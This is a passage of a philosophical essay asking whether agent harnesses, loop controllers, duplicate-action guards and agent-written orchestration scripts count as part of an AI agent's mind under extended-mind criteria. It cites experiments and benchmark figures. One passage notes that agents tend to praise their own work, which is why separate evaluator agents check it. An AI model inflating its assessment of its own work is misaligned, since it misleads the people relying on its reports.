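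Who starts the check also matters, at least for Smart and colleagues, given their verdict on Digital Andy. The agent asked for the test run in step 4, whereas in a send-back the controller runs the tests without being asked. On their view, the run the agent requested is a better candidate for self-checking, even if both runs return the same message. Khan and Lipizzi's argument for code that always checks would favour the controller's run.

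Send-back does worst on endorsement. A thread can examine the test report and conclude that the test is wrong, which it can't do with a cap. An employee can usually argue with a supervisor, but the controller checks only whether the test passes, so the thread's objection changes nothing and the agent gets the same report again. If the test is faulty and the agent may not change it, the loop ends only when it reaches a cap.

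## Loop controllers supplied by developers

A loop controller can do several things besides calling the network again, such as sending work back. The controller in the shop example only carries out requests and adds the results to the text. Controllers in working products do more, and some of these additional functions affect how the agent goes about its task.

### Between one call and the next

For an experiment with coding agents, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, built three harnesses. The minimal one keeps every earlier step in the text and hands error messages to the network as they come. The controller in the full one also does these jobs:

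- It limits the text to about 32,000 tokens, summarises older steps and brings back the five that score highest on a word-matching measure of relevance.
- It offers the network only the tools that suit the task and describes them briefly.
- When a tool call fails because of a timeout or a connection error, it tries again up to three times, waiting longer each time.
- It watches for repeated actions and for contradictions in the text, and it can return the run to an earlier saved state.

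Some of this work only passes things along. When the shop agent asks to save its edit to `products.py`, the controller writes the text to disk, and it would do the same if the edit were nonsense. Retrying after a lost connection is similar, because the code reacts to the type of error and not to anything about the repair. Other steps settle a question that a person doing the job would also have to settle, such as which earlier findings matter now or whether somebody has already done this piece of work. The difference is one of degree, but it changes how the criteria come out:

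| Criterion | Saving a requested edit | Choosing which old steps the network sees again |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Met, since every edit goes through it | Met, since it runs whenever the text grows too long |
| Easy access | Met | Met, and the thread doesn't even have to ask |
| Endorsement | Met, and the thread could reread the file to check | Met largely by default, since the thread no longer sees the full text of what the code dropped |
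| Two-way coupling | Met, though the confirmation rarely changes anything | Met, since past steps shape the selection and the selection shapes the next step |
| Parity | Doubtful | Plausibly met |

The parity verdicts differ because the two jobs would play different roles in a person. Carrying out a finished request resembles a nerve passing a movement to the hand, which few people would call thinking. Bringing back an earlier step because it bears on the present one resembles being reminded of something. Smart and colleagues would object that the network did not request the reminder, as they did with Digital Andy. But many of Inga's memories also come to her without her seeking them, as when a street name reminds her of an exhibition. Excluding a resource on that ground would also exclude much of ordinary memory.

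Copying the whole history into the next call is harder to classify. In a person, the equivalent is remembering what one has just done, and nobody could reason across several steps without it. But the copying requires no judgement about the task, and the content is in the text, not the code. Ark forwards only the four latest iterations, which adds a choice about what to keep. Because the rule is the same for every task and ignores which steps were useful, it is more like a memory fading than like selecting what to remember.

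### A guard against repeated work

Khan and Lipizzi's loop guard does settle a question about the task, because it stops an agent from doing the same job twice. In their experiment, the agent handled 24 simulated security alerts in four turns of six, and half of the alerts were reworded duplicates of earlier ones. For each alert, the network either proposed an investigation or skipped the alert as a duplicate. The network received only the last four exchanges, so by the time a duplicate arrived, the original was often no longer among them.

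When the network proposed an investigation, the guard took the line of the reply that named the machine and the type of alert, and blocked the proposal if the same line appeared in a store of past investigations. Khan and Lipizzi had found that comparing the alerts' full wording wouldn't work, because unrelated alerts written from one template looked more alike than two descriptions of the same incident. So the network did the harder part, reducing each alert to a short label, and the guard did little more than check that label against earlier ones.

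To test their reading of availability as a limit on delay, Khan and Lipizzi gave the guard a budget of 100 milliseconds per turn for lookups, then added an artificial delay to each one. The store's answers stayed correct throughout. When the remaining time couldn't cover another lookup, later investigations in that turn went ahead without a check. Two small OpenAI networks each worked through five sets of alerts at every delay:

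| Added delay per lookup | Lookups that fitted the budget, per run | Repeated investigations out of 12, GPT-5-nano | Repeated investigations out of 12, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Khan and Lipizzi found a difference between no added delay and 110 milliseconds, with a p-value of 0.0079 for each network. They compared the real grouping of the ten results with all 252 ways of splitting them into two groups of five. Only the real grouping and its mirror image give so large a gap, so the p-value is 2/252, the lowest this test can return with five runs on each side. The guard never blocked a new alert by mistake.

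At 110 milliseconds no lookup fits into the budget, so that row shows the agent without a working guard. Without it, the networks recognised about five of the twelve duplicates; when working, the guard caught the other seven. The delay caused repeated work only by preventing checks. Khan developed the store used in the experiment, but its exact speed matters little, since an extra 5 milliseconds made no difference.

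The result depends on the time budget, which the researchers set at 100 milliseconds because that is about a tenth of a one-second reasoning step and roughly the longest wait that people perceive as instant. With 500 milliseconds per turn, GPT-5-nano's guard had time for about 15 of the slowest lookups, and the agent repeated 1.6 investigations. With no time limit, 19 lookups at 110 milliseconds would have added about two seconds to the whole run, and the guard would have worked.

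That makes the time budget a doubtful way to interpret the easy-access criterion. Otto has to remember his purpose while he turns the pages, so a slower search takes him more effort. The network computes nothing while a controller waits for a store, and it receives the same text however long the wait. A delay makes access harder for the thread only if someone has set a deadline. The budget reflects how long engineers and users will wait, and Clark and Chalmers had already allowed for slow access in the case of Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked.

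Khan and Lipizzi also apply their formula to people. If a deliberate act takes about a second and a person's memory takes 50 to 200 milliseconds to respond, the formula allows roughly 0.6 to 2 lookups per act, which fits the strict limits on human working memory. Otto's notebook takes seconds to consult, so they class it as extended long-term memory. On this reading, a resource's speed determines which kind of memory it resembles, and even a slow resource may belong to the mind.

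### Who accepts the guard's answer?

The experiment also bears on Khan and Lipizzi's claim that such a guard meets the endorsement condition by construction. Otto looks up the address in his notebook and believes it, but in the guard, the code handles both steps. The thread proposed an investigation, and the code stopped it regardless of how the thread would have judged the stored record. If a colleague quietly removed copies of already-sent letters from a person's outbox, no duplicates would go out, but the person wouldn't have remembered sending the originals.

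If the thread is the subject, the guard operates without the thread's endorsement. Treating the whole agent, guard included, as the subject would save the claim, but only by assuming that the guard is part of the agent.

The guard does better on parity. Suppose a person's brain checked each intended action against what the person had already done and held back repeats. Psychologists would count that process as part of memory or self-control. People don't examine and accept its output either. Someone reaches for the salt, stops, and only then realises that the soup already has some. Unlike a turn cap, the guard also responds to the state of the work, since it blocks a proposal only when the record shows the same job.

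The two criteria give different results for the same few lines of code. The endorsement condition comes from a case in which information reaches a person, who then acts on it, whereas the guard acts on the information directly. Khan and Lipizzi describe the guard as doing "cognitive work the models cannot", but also insist that the store did not make the model smarter. These claims are compatible if the work belongs to the agent and not to the network, but the thread's endorsement can't be the reason for attributing the work to the agent.

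They also tested an arrangement with no guard, which leaves acceptance to the thread. At the start of each turn, the controller put the store's contents into the text, and the network judged the alerts for itself. GPT-5-nano repeated 0.6 investigations on average and GPT-5-mini 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from the guard's zero. All the repeats came from a single set of alerts, probably because a list made at the start of a turn can't include work done later in that turn. This arrangement is much closer to Otto's case, since the thread reads a record, relies on it and could in principle doubt it. It therefore fits the endorsement condition better than the guard does, although it prevented slightly fewer repeats.

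A second piece of Khan and Lipizzi's code raises a different problem. In their other task, a user planning a trip mentions five lasting requirements, and the agent must list them after they have dropped out of the text. The network could save facts with a tool but often saved the same one several times. Khan and Lipizzi added a filter that skipped a save when the store already held something similar, but still returned "saved" to the network. Depending on the network, average recall ranged from 3.6 to 4.8 facts out of five without the filter and from 4.8 to 5.0 with it. The filter blocked 109 duplicates and no new facts.

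The thread continues from a false report without checking it. It is as if a helper crossed out the repeated entries in Otto's notebook each night without telling him. Otto loses nothing he needs and trusts the notebook as before, so the endorsement condition is met. It would also be met if the helper were careless or malicious and Otto hadn't yet noticed. The condition requires only that the subject accept the resource, so it can't distinguish good hidden maintenance from bad.

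Neither the store nor the filter was necessary for this short task. When Khan and Lipizzi told the network to end every reply with a line restating all the requirements so far, it recalled all five in all twenty runs. The thread's memory was then in its own words, which meets every condition on the list, perhaps including past endorsement. Over 25 turns, however, restating cost 23 to 58% more than running an agent with no memory aid, while the store with the filter cost 0 to 26% more, so the controller mainly reduced the cost of remembering here.

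### The same network in different harnesses

Two-way coupling also requires that the agent does worse without the code. Removing a loop controller altogether leaves no agent to test, so researchers compare the same network under controllers that do more or less. Zhang and colleagues gave three networks of similar ability 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Each network worked in all three harnesses, with the same limit of 50 steps. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

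| Network | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching harnesses changed a network's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while switching networks within one harness changed the score by only 2.5 to 5.0 points. Each of the three networks scored highest in one harness, so a ranking made with any single harness would be misleading.

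The comparison between harness and network is less striking than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues chose networks with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard. The network would have mattered more if they had included a much weaker one. They accept this and limit their thesis to long tasks and networks of comparable strength. The removal test relies on the drop within each row, which doesn't depend on which networks they chose. They also collect results from elsewhere that show larger drops. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a smaller set of problems in one harness and 34% in another.

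The reason the scores rose matters more here than the size of the increase. The improved harness shortens the text, brings back relevant old steps, offers fewer tools and turns raw errors into structured messages. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and concluded that it reduced noise without adding knowledge. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible repair but ran out of steps, lost track of something in the long history or broke another part of the program. For GPT-5.4, the improved harness also cut the total text processed from 18.9 million tokens to 9.7 million. Part of this gain is like the benefit of a tidy desk, which helps a person work but isn't part of their thinking. Bringing back relevant steps is different, because it has the claim by parity given in the table above.

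The full harness adds checks after each step, detection of repeated actions, and recovery from errors. In the logs, these checks flagged failed edits, test commands that tested nothing, and repairs that would break something else, and the network then acted on the warnings. This is better evidence of coupling, because the code responds to what the agent has just done and the agent responds to the code. The harness also meets the endorsement criterion better than Khan and Lipizzi's guard does, because the thread can weigh a warning in the text. But the harness changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

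Zhang and colleagues use terms from control theory, describing the network as a policy, a rule that maps what it receives to an action, and the harness as the controller that governs it. Because the network can correct itself only through what the harness puts into the text, they conclude that adaptation, recovery from errors and coherence over a long task are properties of the controller. This reverses Otto's case, as if the notebook decided what Otto saw and when he moved. Their conclusion goes too far, because the network has to interpret each warning and work out the repair. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the network and harness jointly govern the agent's behaviour, which is how Clark and Chalmers describe a coupled system.

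### Control steps that moved into the network

Applying the parity principle usually means imagining that an outside process moves into the head. Developers sometimes do something close to this in practice when they delete a piece of the harness that a newer network no longer needs. Anthropic tested its harness for building whole applications by removing one component at a time to see which still mattered. It reasoned that every component encodes an assumption about what the network can't do by itself.

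One of the components was the context reset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, so the harness cleared the context entirely and started a fresh agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this habit, so Anthropic dropped the resets, which its *Scaling Managed Agents* calls "dead weight". Opus 4.5 doesn't reset its own context, so the control step was removed rather than moved into the network.

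The next component divided the work into sprints, in which the agent built one feature at a time. Anthropic removed the sprints with Opus 4.6, and the agent still worked coherently for more than two hours while building a music production program. This comes closer to a parity test, since people divide up large jobs by thinking. It is unclear whether Opus 4.6 divides the job in its own reasoning or can handle more of it at once.

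The coding agent Amp is a clearer example. Its developers had added a to-do feature that kept the agent on track. Amp's *TODOs Are Done* explains that they removed it because, with Opus 4.5, the agent tracks its work without a list. The tracking continues, but in a different place.

The choice of what the network reads has also moved from the controller to the network. A controller usually adds every tool result to the text in full, even if the network needs only one column of a large table. A developer can build a fixed filter into the tool, but Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) recommends letting Claude write a short program to pick out the data it needs, so that "the orchestration decision moves from the harness to the model". On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, this raised Opus 4.6's accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. Anthropic (2026) lists managing context and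 using tools reliably among the abilities that used to need heavy scaffolding and have since "moved into the model".

The harness sets the conditions for summarising old text, but the network has always written the summaries. On BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much summarising Anthropic's setup allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The code around the summaries didn't change, so the better choice of what to keep came from the network.

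If keeping track of tasks counts as thinking when the network does it, the parity principle seems to imply that it already counted when a list did it. But that inference requires the process to stay the same while its location changes, as in Wheeler's version of the principle. In these cases the process changed too. For example, a fixed filter returns the same column whatever the agent is looking for, while Claude's own filtering depends on the question. Similarly, a child who learns the times tables can take over a calculator's job, but this doesn't settle whether the calculator was doing part of the thinking.

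The moves still show that several controller functions are of a kind that a network can perform, which could previously only be imagined. Gu, who divides an agent into six parts, makes the related observation that the network's reasoning and the construction of its text are the hardest to separate, because a stronger network can make up for a messier text and a better text can make up for a weaker network. When two parts can compensate for each other in this way, it is arbitrary to call only one of them cognitive. Someone who doubts that the network thinks at all will conclude instead that neither part is cognitive.

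Anthropic kept two components of its harness. A planner expands a short request into a full specification, because the agent attempted too little without one. An evaluator clicks through the finished application and reports faults. Each is a separate agent with its own network. Anthropic uses a separate evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work, and it found making an evaluator sceptical much easier than making the builder self-critical. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for jobs the builder could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. It is useful because it doesn't share the builder's favourable view, so it works more like a colleague than like an inner sense of quality. By Clark's measure, it is a good example of an external source, because its reports matter most when they contradict what the thread already accepts.

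### Scaffolding, brain, memory or environment

Engineers' descriptions of the controller imply different answers about where it belongs. *Agent Harness Design* calls the harness "software scaffolding" that turns raw intelligence into a working agent, which places the intelligence in the network, as Trivedy does. Yet *Scaling Managed Agents*, published by the same company in the same month, divides an agent into a "brain" (Claude together with its harness), the "hands" (the tools and the places where code runs) and the session (a log of everything that has happened). Bolin goes further and describes the agent as the thing that takes in the user's request and prepares instructions for the model, which makes the network something the agent consults.

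These names mostly reflect how engineers want to divide their programs. Anthropic grouped the harness with Claude so that the tools could fail or change separately. But the design also separates the harness from the log, which is relevant to the criteria. If a harness crashes, the system starts a new one, which reads the log and continues from the last event. A thread can therefore survive losing its controller but not its log. The log is like Otto's notebook, and the controller is more like his habit of opening it. Any program that does the same job can replace the controller, which suggests that the candidate for inclusion in the mind is the controller's function, not a particular copy of the code.

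CoALA, a 2023 framework for language agents, classifies an agent's code as procedural memory, the kind that stores skills and habits. The framework draws on symbolic cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how the mind as a whole works, and divides an agent's memory into the kinds that psychologists distinguish in people. Its procedural memory also includes the skills in the network's weights. People usually acquire procedural memory through practice, as in learning to ride a bicycle, whereas developers write a controller before the agent's first task. That difference isn't decisive, since Clark's Martians are born with their rotator and still use it to think. But the classification assumes that the code belongs to the agent, so it can't be used as evidence that the code does.

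Some developers copy their control flow from theories of human thought. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) collects examples and represents each as a graph of networks or tools, with arrows that fix the order in which they run. One agent that recommends what to say in a difficult conversation first lists advice, then drafts candidate sentences, describes the likely listeners, simulates their reactions and picks the best sentence. The order follows a model in which people choose their words by imagining how others will take them. Another agent has separate modules for breaking down a task, proposing actions and spotting errors, modelled on the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning.

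The parity argument for developer-written control flow is strongest here, because the standard comes from a scientific account of cognition rather than from intuition about what thinking feels like. If the cognitive model is right, people go through these steps in this order when they think, and a controller that imposes the same order performs the same function. The networks still do the processing within each step, while the code supplies the method. It is less clear whether a method counts as part of the thinking when someone else has set it. A pupil who follows a teacher's instructions for a proof thinks at every step, but the plan is the teacher's until the pupil learns it.

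*Externalization in LLM Agents* describes the harness as a cognitive environment. It draws on the psychologist Donald Norman's view that an aid often changes the task instead of strengthening the person. A shopping list, for example, replaces recalling the items with recognising them, but doesn't enlarge anyone's memory. The survey also uses David Kirsh's work on how people arrange their surroundings to simplify choices. On this account, the harness sets the limits of what an agent can know, remember and do by controlling what enters the text, which actions are possible and which failures become visible. The survey adopts Clark and Chalmers's idea that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance, but explicitly does not commit to their stronger claim about what a mind is made of.

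That caution leaves room for two readings. An environment can shape thinking without being part of it, as a quiet library does. But the survey also invokes Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, which locates thinking across people, tools and shared practices, and describes an agent's intelligence as spread over the network, its memory, its tools and the rules that govern them. The first reading fits a restricted set of tools or a ban on certain commands, which narrow what the agent can do without taking part in any step. It fits the duplicate-action guard less well, because the guard compares each new proposal with a record of past work, as a person does when remembering that a job is finished.

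## Orchestration code the agent writes itself

Otto wrote his own notebook, but developers wrote nearly all the control code discussed so far. Some agents now write part of their orchestration code while they work. Fu and colleagues class this as agent-initiated code, as opposed to infrastructure that the system provides. An agent writes such a program, runs it, revises it after seeing the result, and sometimes keeps it or shares it with other agents. Many of these programs, such as a test for a bug, control nothing, but others call the network repeatedly and set the conditions for stopping.

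### A loop written during the task

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a system for texts too long for a network to read at once. Suppose a user supplies 5,000 search queries and asks how many of them are about a place. A run could go like this:

1. The developers' code stores the queries as a variable in a Python session. The network receives only the length of the text, its first lines and instructions for reaching the rest.
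2. The network writes code that prints a sample. The developers' code runs it and adds the start of the printout to the network's text.
3. The network writes a loop that sends the queries to a second network in batches and stores the answers:

```
labels = []
for batch in batches_of_100(queries):
    labels = labels + ask_network("Label each query by type: " + batch)
```

4. The network prints a few labels. If they look wrong, it rewrites the request and runs the loop again.
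5. The network writes code that counts the place labels and puts the total in a variable called `Final`. The developers' code looks for that variable after every step and returns its value to the user.

The developers wrote the outer loop, which keeps calling the first network until `Final` exists. The first network wrote the inner loop, which divides the work and sets the number of calls. In step 3 the second network runs fifty times while the first one does nothing.

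Zhang and his co-authors tested GPT-5 on four kinds of long task, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the inner calls. OOLONG requires labelling and counting nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries. BrowseComp-Plus hides the answer among 1,000 documents, and CodeQA asks about a large body of program code. The scores are percentages:

| Arrangement | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | BrowseComp-Plus | CodeQA |
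|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 receives the text directly | 44.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 (text too long) | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 writes code that cannot call a network | 36.0 | 43.9 | 88.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 writes code that can call a network | 56.0 | 58.0 | 91.3 | 62.0 |

The last two rows show how much agent-written orchestration contributes. It helps a lot when the answer depends on nearly every entry, and little when the task is mostly finding the right passage. It can also lower scores, as it did for a second network, Qwen3-Coder, which scored 66.0 on CodeQA without inner calls and 56.0 with them. Its programs often contained syntax errors.

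A network may lack the skill to write good orchestration code. In *DynaFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an open network, Qwen3.5-27B, write programs that divided a question among copies of itself. Before any training, it was less accurate on five of six question sets when it had to write such programs than when it answered directly. The exception was HotpotQA, where the programs could search the web and direct answers couldn't. Li and colleagues then trained only the network that wrote the programs. Across all 688 questions, it reached 88.1% when it had to write a program and 77.2% when it answered directly. HotpotQA accounts for 64 of the 75 questions that separate the two scores, so web access probably explains much of the gap.

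### What the criteria say about such code

The untrained Qwen network does better without such code on most of the questions, so on those it fails one part of two-way coupling. The trained network passes, but only by a small margin when HotpotQA is excluded. The other part, continual influence in both directions, fits the recursive system well, because the network's code determines what comes back, and that changes the code it writes next. Zhang and his co-authors found that their agents often recovered from a poor first division of the task.

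Claude Code's script-writing feature is less tightly coupled. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the script decides what runs next and holds the intermediate results, so only the final answer reaches the conversation that started it. The Scrabble player looks at the tiles after every move, whereas the agent writes the script and waits. The agent can edit the script and run it again, so each still influences the other, but in much larger steps.

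Agent-written code meets the endorsement criterion better than a sampler or a hidden filter does. In the recursive system, the first network relies on thousands of labels it never reads, but it can print any of them. Claude can likewise open its script file, so it doesn't trust the code merely by default. It may still trust the code too much, because agents tend to favour their own work. According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), one purpose of the scripts is to counter this tendency by having separate agents check the work, so a thread may write code that guards against its own judgement.

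Availability is the hardest criterion for this code to meet, because an agent may use a script once and never again. In DeepSeek's harness, as *Dalek* (2026) describes it, a package that the network defines during a run stays only in working memory, and a restart erases it unless a separate configuration step has made it permanent. A script used once, like the Tetris button, can therefore be part of only a single episode of thinking.

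Whether the code was worth writing can also depend on reuse. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, discuss an agent that made its own tools for looking up and summarising spreadsheet data. On the first task, tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but the job took 55% longer and used 16% more tokens. After five similar tasks, the agent had saved about 110,000 tokens in total. Wei and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures are inconsistent for the first task, and that nobody has repeated the runs.

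Saving a script makes it more available but complicates its history. In Claude Code, the user saves the script, and if it goes into the project folder, everyone who copies the project gets it. A colleague's agent can then run a script that it neither wrote nor examined. Wei and colleagues allow a person to approve a change to a harness, and later runs load the result. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) distinguishes a capable agent that repairs its own harness from a separate program that repairs the harness of a small or specialised agent. In the second arrangement, an AI wrote the code, but the agent that uses it never considered it.

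### Must the agent have approved the code?

This history matters only if past endorsement is a genuine requirement, which Clark and Chalmers themselves doubted. *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* (Piredda and Di Francesco, 2020) traces the dispute since then. Critics including Robert Rupert argued that the other three conditions are too easy to meet. By those conditions, if Otto constantly used and trusted an efficient telephone directory, he would already believe every number in it, including those he had never looked up. Requiring past endorsement removes these unwanted beliefs. But Rupert also noted that conscious endorsement is an internal process, so requiring it for outside records gives the traditional inner subject a privileged position after all.

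By 2008 Clark was calling the condition too strong to keep, though he granted that dropping it "opens the floodgates" to beliefs nobody wants to attribute. Khan and Lipizzi leave it out when they apply the conditions to agents.

Piredda and Di Francesco replace the historical condition with one about use. Philosophers call equipment transparent when its user doesn't notice it, as when a skilled carpenter attends to the job and not to the hammer. They propose that the directory's contents can be among Otto's beliefs if the directory meets the first three conditions, he uses it without noticing it, and the information it provides reaches his consciousness. Web pages found through Google still fail the endorsement condition, as they do in Clark's account.

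The transparency condition concerns experience, so it has to be adapted to a question about functional cognition. The nearest equivalent is that the thread uses the code without reasoning about it. By this measure a developer's loop is highly transparent, since the thread seldom has any reason to mention it. A script that the agent is still writing and debugging is far from transparent. Transparency therefore ranks the two in the opposite order from past endorsement, and the agent's ability to inspect and revise its script, which helped the script meet the endorsement criterion, counts against it here.

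Facchin, in *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing*, identifies a related clash in Clark's later work, which suggests that people attend to outside resources even while those resources extend their minds. Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, deny that transparency is a criterion for extension. Inga's case supports them. She may be well aware of the effort of searching her memory for a name, but the memory is still hers. Similarly, a script doesn't fall outside an agent's thinking just because the agent stops to examine it.

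### One loop, two authors

Suppose that in the shop example the repair depends on this loop:

```
tries = 0
report = run_tests()
while report shows a failure and tries < 3:
    ask_helper("Repair this failure: " + report)
    report = run_tests()
    tries = tries + 1
```

In the first case, a developer wrote these lines a year ago, and the product runs them whenever a user asks it to fix a failing test. In the second, the agent reads the user's request, writes the same lines and runs them. In both, each repair goes to a helper with a fresh text, and the last report returns to the thread that is dealing with the user. The second case is realistic, since Anthropic's documentation suggests asking Claude for a script that keeps fixing errors until a check passes or two rounds bring no progress. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes such a loop at the end of a much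 larger job, translating the Bun software into another programming language. The loop ran until the program built and its tests ran cleanly.

| Criterion | Developer's loop | Agent's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Same function | Same function |
| Two-way coupling while the loop runs | Same exchanges | Same exchanges |
| Endorsement | The thread goes on from the last report | The thread goes on from the last report |
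| Availability | There for every repair | There once, unless someone saves it |
| Past endorsement | Not met | Met |

The loops differ only on availability, which favours the developer's loop, and past endorsement, which favours the agent's. Clark and Chalmers said these two conditions involve a subject's history.

The loop contributes the same thing whether the agent or the developer wrote it. One reason to count only the agent's loop as part of its mind is that the agent chose it for this problem, judging that a repair might take several attempts and that three were enough, whereas the developer picked three for everyone. But that judgement took place in the network and its text while the agent was writing the script, before the loop ran. Similarly, a person who sets an alarm before adding up a bill has made a judgement about the sum, but the alarm is no more a part of the adding than one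 set by somebody else. The agent's choice does mean that the thread did more of the planning over the whole episode, from request to answer, than it did when the developer wrote the loop.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) describes the extreme case of agent authorship. The network's whole output is a program that also decides what text the network receives next. The harness only runs this program, and the developer supplies no outer loop. O'Connor proves that a network in this position can set up any orchestration rule that a computer can carry out. Conversely, a developer could fix in advance any program that the network writes. O'Connor concludes that the distinguishing feature is who is responsible for the rule.

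The experiments come close to the case where the agent writes a loop identical to its developer's. When the networks arranged their own work, they mostly wrote an ordinary agent loop, calling themselves once per turn. On 300 software problems, GPT-5.4 solved 171 this way and 172 in Codex, with the same reasoning setting. In its own loop, it discarded old tool results more freely and processed about a third as many tokens. O'Connor's instructions had encouraged it to discard them, so a loop the agent writes can be partly its developer's work. On AppWorld, a test of operating everyday apps, the self-written arrangement did much worse, at 42% against 63%.

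The difference in responsibility would matter if a loop deleted someone's files, but it doesn't settle what belongs to a mind. People are responsible for letters they have posted, though the letters are not part of their thinking. Clark's Martians never chose their rotator, yet it counts as part of their thinking.

Anyone who still wants to count only the loop the agent wrote as part of its mind needs a condition about the past. But then, if the user saves the script and a new thread runs it tomorrow, that thread is in the same position as one that runs the developer's loop, even though the network, the file and the result are unchanged. The approval could carry over only if the subject lasted longer than a thread. The new thread could instead read the script and adapt it to its own task, treating it as a template, as Anthropic suggests prompting Claude to do with shared scripts. The thread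 would then have endorsed the loop for itself, though the loop might run exactly as it would have if the thread hadn't read it.

Criteria based only on present function must therefore classify both loops the same way, and this pair suggests that is the better result. Authorship can still matter under these criteria, because the agent could write a different loop for each of a hundred tasks, while the developer's loop would stay the same. The parity principle can count this as a functional difference, but the difference lies in the activity of writing loops, not in any single loop once it is running.

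## The objection that coupling does not make something a part

Availability, easy access, endorsement and two-way coupling all concern the connection between a piece of code and a thread. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that no connection, however close, makes one thing part of another. Marsh (2010), in *Introduction to the special issue "Extended Mind"*, dates the first sustained criticism of Clark and Chalmers to Adams and Aizawa's work in 2001. Their later essay *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which Clark is asked why a pencil thought that two and two make four, and answers that it was coupled to the mathematician.

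Adams and Aizawa use the name "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that an object is part of a thinker because it is causally connected to the thinker. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle are closely connected to it, but they are not part of the muscle. When they release the chemical that makes the muscle contract, the release is not part of the contraction. Likewise, Otto could carry his notebook everywhere, use it constantly and trust it completely, but for Adams and Aizawa this would only describe his relation to the notebook and would not make it part of his mind. They add that, by Clark's conditions, a rock would be part of someone's memory if the person always carried it, often used it and trusted it.

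The rock is a weak example because the conditions from Otto's case concern information, and a rock holds none for its owner to retrieve. The nerve is a much better model for orchestration code. The nerve is always there and acts at the right moment, and the muscle responds automatically to its signal and doesn't contract without it.

### The inference for a loop

Adams and Aizawa, in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, separate two versions of the argument they reject. One goes straight from the connection to membership. The other goes by way of a system that thinker and object form together. For a loop controller that runs tools and brings back relevant old steps, the longer version looks like this:

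1. The thread reasons about why the shop's test fails.
2. The controller runs reliably, and the thread's work typically goes through it.
3. The thread continues from the controller's results without checking them.
4. The controller and the thread affect each other at every turn, and the agent does worse without the controller.
5. So the thread and the controller form one system, and that system reasons about the test.
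6. So the controller's work is part of the reasoning.

Steps 1 to 4 can be true. Adams and Aizawa are also willing to grant step 5, since they allow that people and their tools may form cognitive systems. The mistake is inferring step 6, because a system can do something that some of its components don't do. An air-conditioning system cools the air, but its thermostat only opens and closes a circuit. Similarly, a sound system's volume control does not make sound, and a computer's fan does not compute.

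The fan in the server that runs the network is a good check on the argument for the controller. It is on whenever the network is, and the thread depends on it without ever checking it. The influence goes both ways, since the fan speeds up when the chips work harder and the chips slow down if the fan fails. Yet nobody would infer that the fan's turning is part of the reasoning about the shop's test.

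A defender of the controller can reply that the fan responds only to heat, whereas the controller responds to what the thread has just done. This distinction is sound, and it also separates an alarm clock from a person's sense of having finished. But it concerns what the controller does, not how closely it is coupled to the thread, and Adams and Aizawa would say that we should have asked about the controller's function from the start.

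Aizawa repeated the charge in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2010). He accepts that most people in the debate recognise the simplest version as a fallacy, but argues that advocates of extended cognition underestimate how often it still appears in their work. Writers on AI agents may be tempted to make the same mistake, as when Mainen infers a different cognitive system from page reads. Someone could similarly infer that a harness is part of an agent's mind because the agent performs worse without it.

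Even if the argument from coupling fails, the code could still be part of the agent's mind, and one argument for including it doesn't rely on coupling. The case for counting a controller's choice of old steps rested on its resemblance to being reminded of something, which is a similarity in function. Adams and Aizawa accept the parity principle, which they take to mean only that location does not decide what is cognitive. But anyone who argues from function assumes that being reminded is thinking and that the controller does the same thing, and they need some account of what thinking is to defend this.

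### Content of its own, and a special kind of process

Adams and Aizawa call such an account a mark of the cognitive. They admit that psychology has no well-established one, but propose that cognitive processes must involve non-derived content and be causal processes of a distinctive kind.

A state has content if it is about something. A stop sign and a fuel gauge have derived content, because they mean what they do through social convention. A person's mental representation of a tree means a tree without anyone having agreed that it should. Adams and Aizawa say a state has non-derived content if it gets that content by satisfying natural conditions that don't depend on other states with content. They leave the details to existing theories, such as Jerry Fodor's. They also explain why brain states can't get their content from convention. To agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender, people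 need to be able to pick out the flag, but nobody can pick out a particular brain state and agree on what it will mean.

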